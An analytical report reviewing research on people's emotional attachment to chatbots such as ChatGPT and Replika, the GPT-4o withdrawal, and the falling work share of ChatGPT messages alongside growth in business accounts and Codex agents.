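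The Replika users were older (39 on average, against 32) and had less education and lower incomes. They also reported more depression, but the groups did not clearly differ in loneliness or anxiety after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Both groups trusted their chatbot's competence about equally, but Replika users trusted theirs much more on a personal level. For example, they were more willing to admit their worst mistakes to it.

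Participants had chosen their own chatbot, so these differences don't show how either product affects people. A person who wants a confidant has a reason to pick Replika.

### Relationships that began by accident

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in the Reddit group r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members at the time. Only about 250 posts (16.7%) described how the relationship with the AI began. In 10.2% of all posts it began unintentionally, and in 6.5% the person had sought a companion or emotional help.

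The paper's overview attributes the whole 10.2% to productivity use, but its detailed breakdown attributes only 6.6% to productivity and most of the rest to entertainment or curiosity. Among the posts that gave an origin, about six in ten described a relationship that started by accident, and these include the roughly four in ten that described practical work becoming personal. One member had spent months with ChatGPT on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry before any romance began.

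Members also have a reason to say they never sought an AI partner, because outsiders mock them as lonely or desperate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that introductions in the group follow a recognisable script in which people stress this point. Some of these accounts will be accurate, but a person who had been looking for company might leave that out.

ChatGPT and other OpenAI products appeared as the partner in 36.7% of posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. This shows that people form romantic attachments to general-purpose assistants. The figures are weak evidence that assistants produce more of these attachments than companion products do, because Replika's users have their own Reddit group.

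Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, examined 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured talk of relationships and attachment.

A more basic limit is that these posts are retrospective accounts by people who ended up in a relationship with an AI. They cannot show how many people who ask ChatGPT for help with a project will form one. In mid-2025, the group had about one member for every 26,000 weekly ChatGPT users. Most people with an AI partner probably never join such a group, but people who use ChatGPT for work and feel nothing for it certainly far outnumber them.

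### A few heavy users

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI and MIT analysed more than 3 million conversations, focusing on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of the mode's users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

The researchers then looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English. For most of the emotional signs they measured, such as seeking support or expressing affection, the typical user showed the sign in less than 1% of conversations or never. Among the top tenth of users, the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

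A small group like this can account for most of the emotional conversations. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 show an emotional sign in 1% of their conversations and the other ten show it in 40%. If everyone has the same number of conversations, those ten people have about 82% of the emotional ones. An average for all users would describe neither group well.

The researchers also followed power users over time, which is the closest they came to directly testing for drift in ordinary use. For each person, they calculated whether the daily share of conversations with a given sign was rising or falling. Most people's share stayed flat or fell, while a small minority's rose. Some may have drifted before the tracking began, since they were already heavy users by then. But if regular use of an assistant usually led people to confide more, the share should have risen for more of them.

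In November 2024, 4,076 users answered a short survey on ChatGPT's website. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among power users. Those who did showed more signs of emotion in their conversations, which suggests that the automatic sorting detected a real difference between users.

### Four weeks of daily use

OpenAI and MIT also ran a 28-day trial in which they randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the trial. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and those who finished received $100. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

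Each participant used one of three versions of ChatGPT: text only, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice with a warmer manner. Participants were also divided into three groups by topic. The personal group received a daily prompt such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life." The non-personal group discussed subjects such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The open-ended group talked about whatever they liked.

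By the end of the four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also spent slightly less time with other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, the study can't establish whether ChatGPT caused either change. A holiday or a change of season could have had the same effect.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent, so something else in their lives may explain both the heavier use and the worse results, as with the surveys on loneliness.

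The comparison between voice and text is stronger, because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The effects were tiny (coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4) and faded with longer daily use. At high levels of use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than those who typed.

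The topics had a less expected effect. People in the personal group ended slightly lonelier than those in the open-ended group, but they were less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence. People can evidently come to rely on a chatbot without telling it anything private, so a company that watched only for emotional conversations would miss some of those at risk.

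### Whether people still want to talk to people

In the same trial, personal talk with AI reduced people's preference for human support by 10.3% and raised their preference for AI by 11.6%. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) originally reported this result, which is the most widely quoted on this subject. At the start and end of the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human.

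| Daily topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The changes are in percentage points. The non-personal group is the control, because its members used the same chatbot for about as long but kept to other subjects. Subtracting its small changes leaves an effect of about 13 points for choosing AI and 9 points for choosing a human. The personal group was already keener on AI at the start, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. Random assignment should have prevented such a difference in a larger sample.

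Participants could choose both AI and a human, and more than seven in ten of the personal group still wanted to talk to a human at the end. Most of them seem to have added AI as another option. The result is based on what people said they would do, and Shi and colleagues did not record whether anyone called a friend less often.

The open-ended group is the most relevant to whether people start confiding without planning to, because nobody told its members to discuss their feelings. Emotional support made up only about 10% of their conversations, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet their willingness to choose AI rose almost as much. The fall in their preference for humans was too small to rule out chance. The non-personal group barely changed on either measure, so regular chatbot use does not seem to be enough unless something personal comes up.

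Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments to separate people's choice of conversation partner from the partner they got. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute typed conversation. Their analysis covers 944 people. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

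Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Even people who had originally wanted a human became more likely to choose an AI after talking to one, and people who had wanted an AI but got a human became more likely to choose a human. A good conversation with either can change someone's preference, at least for a few minutes. In everyday life, the chatbot has an advantage because it is always available.

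Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the human only if they had chosen the AI. This qualifies a meta-analysis the researchers cite, in which people rated short supportive messages from AI about half a standard deviation better than those from humans. The human listeners were strangers paid to take part, so the experiments cannot show how AI compares with a sister or an old friend.

In a five-week study in the summer of 2024, Microsoft researchers asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on social or emotional conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*). Another 60 used technology as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, and the belief that AI is empathetic rose by 26.

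These numbers probably overstate what would happen without encouragement. The researchers suggested five activities, one of which was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some participants were reporting success at what they had been asked to do. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, since the first rated the chatbot they had been using for weeks and the second rated AI agents in general. And the researchers had recruited people lonelier than average because they hoped to see a larger effect.

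Other research points to benefits or very little effect. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. People in Microsoft's active group became more comfortable using AI to manage stress and seek support, which is useful to someone with nobody else to ask. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between engagement at the start and well-being at the end. Overall, the evidence that people change whom they are willing to talk to is much stronger than the evidence that talking to a chatbot makes them lonelier.

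### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. The change gave researchers an unplanned test of users' attachment to an assistant. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

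Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Nearly half of the posts about work also expressed attachment, including one by a business owner who called the model a creative "partner". This overlap is consistent with some people growing fond of GPT-4o while working with it, but a post written in anger is poor evidence of how the fondness began.

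Users kept protesting after GPT-4o came back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had picked. People who had kept GPT-4o to confide in could therefore lose it while they were confiding.

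OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, so this would be at most about 900,000 people.

That number could overcount or undercount attached users. Some people kept GPT-4o for creative work and felt nothing for it. But most users didn't pay, so they couldn't choose it, and others had already moved their companion to a newer model. Far fewer people protested. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each. OpenAI's separate estimate of heightened attachment, 0.15% of weekly users, is similar in size, but it measures something different and may not describe the same people.

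The loss could be severe for those affected. About 17% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied were about model updates and loss. One person had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o again. The episode is strong evidence that people can become attached to a product sold as an assistant, as some Replika users did to a companion. It is equally strong evidence that few become this attached.

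### Warmth, memory, voice or availability

GPT-4o's defenders most readily cited its warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that they objected partly to its successor's colder personality, and OpenAI acknowledged that they preferred the old model's "conversational style and warmth". But the title of a clinical comparison of GPT models, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), contradicts this explanation, so users may have missed the old model's familiar manner more than its warmth.

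In the 28-day trial, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. The odds of choosing AI almost doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation, equivalent to going from a 32% chance to about 48%. But causation may run the other way, because people who confide more give a chatbot more feelings to validate. Sharing problems predicted the preference almost as strongly.

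The engaging voice is a better test of whether warmth leads people to confide, because the researchers deliberately made it warmer and assigned it at random. It gave empathetic replies in 43% of messages, compared with 29% for the neutral voice. Warmth seems to lengthen conversations a little, since people talked to the engaging voice for about half a minute longer each day, but in this trial they did not express more feelings to it.

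When OpenAI and MIT sorted about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones. In the trial, however, people who typed disclosed more than people who spoke. The most likely reason for the difference is that, outside the trial, people who already want company choose to speak. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is also more private, particularly when somebody else is in the room.

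None of these studies tested memory by switching it off for some users, and in the trial it was on for everyone. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI save old conversations and written descriptions of their partner's style so that they can restore its personality after an update. This shows how much continuity matters once an attachment exists, but it doesn't show that memory creates the attachment. Among ChatGPT's power users, those who had given it standing instructions about themselves or its manner showed no more emotional signs than those who had not. In their review, Shi and colleagues nevertheless want regulators to limit how much chatbots remember from emotional conversations, and to make them tell users when a practical conversation has turned into emotional support. Both ideas would be easy to test on a random group of users first.

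Availability is also untested as an explanation, although people often mention it. One man told Manoli and colleagues that no person would put up with someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A company could help test this by comparing users who can reach a chatbot at night with users who cannot, but none has published such a comparison.

The best-supported explanation is that people expect a chatbot not to judge them. Participants who chose to talk to an AI over a stranger did so mainly because they thought it would be much less judgmental, and to a lesser extent because it seemed more confidential and better at giving advice. Before the conversations, they expected humans to be very slightly more supportive on average. Some of their fear of being judged was mistaken, since people who talked with a human stranger for five minutes rated the listener as considerably less judgmental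 than they had expected.

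## Is work use of chatbots fading?

Work-related messages fell from 51.6% of all messages on personal ChatGPT accounts in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. But people are almost certainly not sending fewer work messages than before. They sent more than three times as many in June 2025 as they had a year earlier, and much other work now goes through business accounts and AI agents, which these figures exclude.

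### Work's falling share

Both percentages come from version 3.0 of OpenAI Signals. In that data, writing's share of messages fell by more than a third, and the share for technical help (programming, mathematics and data analysis) fell by about two-thirds. Practical guidance gained only two percentage points, but according to Rijo it has been the largest topic every month since March 2025.

OpenAI notes that writing and technical help are more common at work than outside it, so it makes sense that their shares fell along with work's share.

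The non-work share of messages was already above 70% by June 2025 in the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, but 67.8% in September 2026 in version 3.0. The lower figure more likely reflects different samples than a small recovery in work use. Version 3.0 starts with a non-work share 4.6 percentage points below the study's figure for the month before, and habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, especially against the trend. The two sources also differ on other topics. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that information-seeking grew less in the new release than in earlier data.

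If the gap of 4.6 percentage points stayed the same, the study's figure for June 2025 (about 73%) would correspond to about 68% in version 3.0, nearly the same as the figure for September 2026. In that case, nearly all of the fall in work's share would have happened in the first year.

Work's share of use has probably not recovered since the steady decline that Axios described through December 2025, though the decline may have slowed. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI said that the balance between work and other uses had continued "in line with past trends" in the first quarter of 2026.

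### More work messages than before

A falling share can hide growth if the total is growing fast enough. Chatterji and colleagues published daily message counts for June 2024 and June 2025, which eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) reproduces:

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million | 716 million | 3.4 times |
| Not work | 238 million | 1,911 million | 8.0 times |
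| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

People sent ChatGPT about 500 million more work messages a day than before, even though work's share of all messages fell from 47% to 27%. The percentages alone could give the false impression that people were giving up on it as a work tool.

Chatterji and colleagues found that work's share of ChatGPT use also fell among people who had joined earlier, so new users with little interest in work do not explain the whole decline. Long-standing users seem to have found additional private uses for ChatGPT or taken some of their work elsewhere.

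There is no equivalent count for September 2026, but work messages have probably kept growing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 700 million in mid-2025. If work messages make up 32.2% of the total, they would have dropped below 716 million a day only if users sent fewer than about 2.2 billion messages a day in total. That would be fewer than two messages a day per weekly user, half the mid-2025 rate.

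A drop that large is unlikely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. It also reports that they have tried twice as many kinds of task by then, but this figure is less informative because it is a running total, which cannot go down.

The same arithmetic applies to the topics whose shares fell most. Technical help's share fell to about a third of its former level, but the total number of messages grew almost sixfold in the first year. If that total has not fallen since, people now send ChatGPT about twice as many technical messages as in mid-2024, and more than three times as many about writing.

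### Business accounts

OpenAI's series covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which people generally manage themselves. Suppose that in 2024 an accountant sent ten work messages and ten private ones a day from her own account. Her firm then buys ChatGPT for its staff, and she sends all her work messages, now twenty a day, from the new account. In Signals, the work share of her messages would fall from 50% to zero, even though she was sending twice as many work messages as before.

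Business accounts may also increase the share of personal conversations in personal accounts. Employees have good reason not to discuss a divorce or a job search in an account their employer controls, so people with both kinds of account will tend to keep such conversations in their personal one.

Business customers provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue by the time its coding agent, Codex, reached 3 million weekly users, and OpenAI expected them to provide as much as consumers by the end of 2026. Companies would be unlikely to spend this much on a tool their staff were abandoning. Still, revenue is a poor measure of usage, because companies pay more per person than consumers, many of whom pay nothing.

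### From chatbots to agents

Signals also leaves out Codex, an AI agent that can open files, run programs and make changes itself. OpenAI released it in April 2025 for software development, but other workers have since started using it.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and it has largely replaced business use of ChatGPT there. The paper found a similar change at other organisations, where adoption was lower and more uneven.

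People also give agents bigger jobs. The share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the same period. This makes message counts a worse measure of how much work people do with AI. A programmer who once asked ChatGPT for forty pieces of code might now get more done by sending Codex one instruction.

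Codex can explain at most a third of the fall in work's share, however. Even if technical help would have stayed at 13.5% without Codex, and all the missing messages were for work, restoring them would add about 10 work messages for every 100 in the series. That would raise work's share from 32.2% to about 38.5%.

Returning work's share to 51.6% would take about 40 extra work messages for every 100. OpenAI describes business use mainly in growth rates and tokens, so outsiders cannot tell whether business accounts and agents add nearly that many. Much of the fall in work's share probably reflects the rapid growth of private use.

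Codex's user base is still small. The Next Web reported about five million weekly users in mid-2026, roughly a fifth of whom were not developers. Those five million users are less than 0.5% of the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that by June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the tokens that OpenAI's models generated for business customers across Codex and ChatGPT. This share overstates how much working time has moved to agents, because one long agent task can generate far more text than a day of short questions.

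High growth rates can also reflect small starting numbers. Since February, the number of people using Codex each week had grown 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. If two of 1,000 lawyers had used it in February, a 108-fold increase would bring the number to 216, less than a quarter of them.

OpenAI wants to sell more of these products, so it has a reason to emphasise the companies that are furthest ahead. The tenth of firms with the heaviest use generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms. At many typical firms, people still seem to use AI mostly through simple chat, where writing is still the most common task.

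Evidence from outside OpenAI also suggests that work use is strong. Anthropic reports that people use Claude mostly for work, and programming came to make up most of OpenRouter's traffic during 2025.

### Information, images or emotional talk

The combined share of ChatGPT messages for writing and technical help fell by 21.6 percentage points between July 2024 and September 2026. The share for images and other media rose by 6.8 points, and practical guidance rose by 2.0. Information-seeking, self-expression and messages that OpenAI's model could not classify together gained the other 12.8 points.

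Southern reports that one message in five is now a request for information, about the same share as writing. That leaves roughly 16% for self-expression and unclassified messages together. This is compatible with the Washington Post's report that self-expression reached 9% in June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024. By the Post's figures, self-expression gained about five points, almost a quarter of the share that writing and technical help lost.

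Only part of that gain is emotional talk, since self-expression also includes greetings and games. In the 2025 study, relationships and personal reflection made up less than half of self-expression. If that proportion has held, emotional talk gained around two points, far fewer than images did.

So people mostly replaced one practical or playful use with another. Changes in the product also explain much of the growth in images. OpenAI links the recent increase to ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. Someone who starts making images for fun lowers work's share of messages without losing interest in using ChatGPT for work.

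The shares also understate the growth in practical guidance. Its share rose by only two points, but it gained hundreds of millions of messages a day because total message volume grew so quickly.

### Talking through decisions at work

People may also be starting to use chatbots more as sounding boards at work. OpenAI matches work messages to activities in O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Rijo (2026) reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of work messages in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, followed by thinking creatively at 15.6% and documenting and recording information at 11.8%. In Germany, making decisions and solving problems accounted for 19.4%.

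Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that making decisions and documenting information were already among the top uses in nearly every occupation in the 2025 study. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote the study, said that even teachers used ChatGPT mostly for documenting information rather than for the category "training and teaching others".

Advice has grown fastest of the uses relevant to this question, rising from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work messages in a year. Over the same period, working with computers, the category that includes programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. Losing those messages would raise every other activity's share, but it would bring advice only to about 5.8%, so most of the rise must have another cause.

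A manager who spends half an hour discussing with ChatGPT whether to hire a second assistant is using it as a sounding board, and such conversations could account for some of these messages. But the O*NET categories are a poor match for that kind of use:

- **Decisions.** The activities that OpenAI lists for its model include editing documents and diagnosing faults in equipment, and O*NET puts both under making decisions and solving problems. Some of the 21.6% may therefore be proofreading.
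- **Advice.** O*NET's category is for giving advice to other people as part of a job, and OpenAI's model looks for what the user is trying to accomplish. A tax consultant preparing an answer for a client would fit it better than a clerk who wants advice about a difficult manager.

OpenAI sorted messages differently in its own review of the first quarter of 2026, and said that creating written and visual materials was still the main work use on consumer plans worldwide, though its share was falling. The two results can both be right, because a manager who asks for a memo comparing two suppliers is making a decision and producing a document. The 21.6% figure is therefore weak evidence that people now talk things through at work more than they ask for finished products.

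There is better evidence that people are using ChatGPT for a wider range of work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Rijo reports that the ten most common activities made up 56.0% of work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% by the third quarter of 2026, averaged over the 74 countries with complete figures.

People also ask chatbots for help with work outside their own occupations. OpenAI excluded tasks common to most jobs, such as scheduling, and found that 43.5% of the remaining work messages were of this kind. A nurse might ask for help with a budget, or a shop owner with a contract. That people keep finding new uses for AI at work suggests they aren't losing interest in it as a productivity tool.

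### Subscriptions, business sales and advertising

A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same whether a subscriber asks about spreadsheets or loneliness, so it gains more from renewals than from long conversations.

People who pay for ChatGPT seem to use it more for work. According to Rijo, work made up about 42% of messages on Go, a paid plan, in September 2026, compared with about a quarter on the free plan. This fits the investor Bryan Kim's concession that people will pay more for help with a specific job than for a product that understands them. The figures do not show that work use makes people subscribe, since people who can afford a subscription may also have jobs in which ChatGPT is more useful.

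Business sales depend much more directly on completed work. An employer who pays for an agent to review contracts wants the review finished and has little reason to care whether the agent is good company. Axios notes that people who used their own ChatGPT accounts for work often persuaded their employers to buy business accounts. A falling work share on personal accounts could mean that OpenAI is losing these advocates, or that many of them have already persuaded their employers and moved their work to business accounts.

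Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to encourage personal use. It shows ads only on the Free and Go plans, where most messages are unrelated to work, and it can show more ads to people who return often. But advertisers probably value a question about which running shoes to buy more than an account of a break-up, so OpenAI has a clearer incentive to encourage conversations about shopping, travel and recipes than emotional ones. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, so it depends more on subscribers and businesses.
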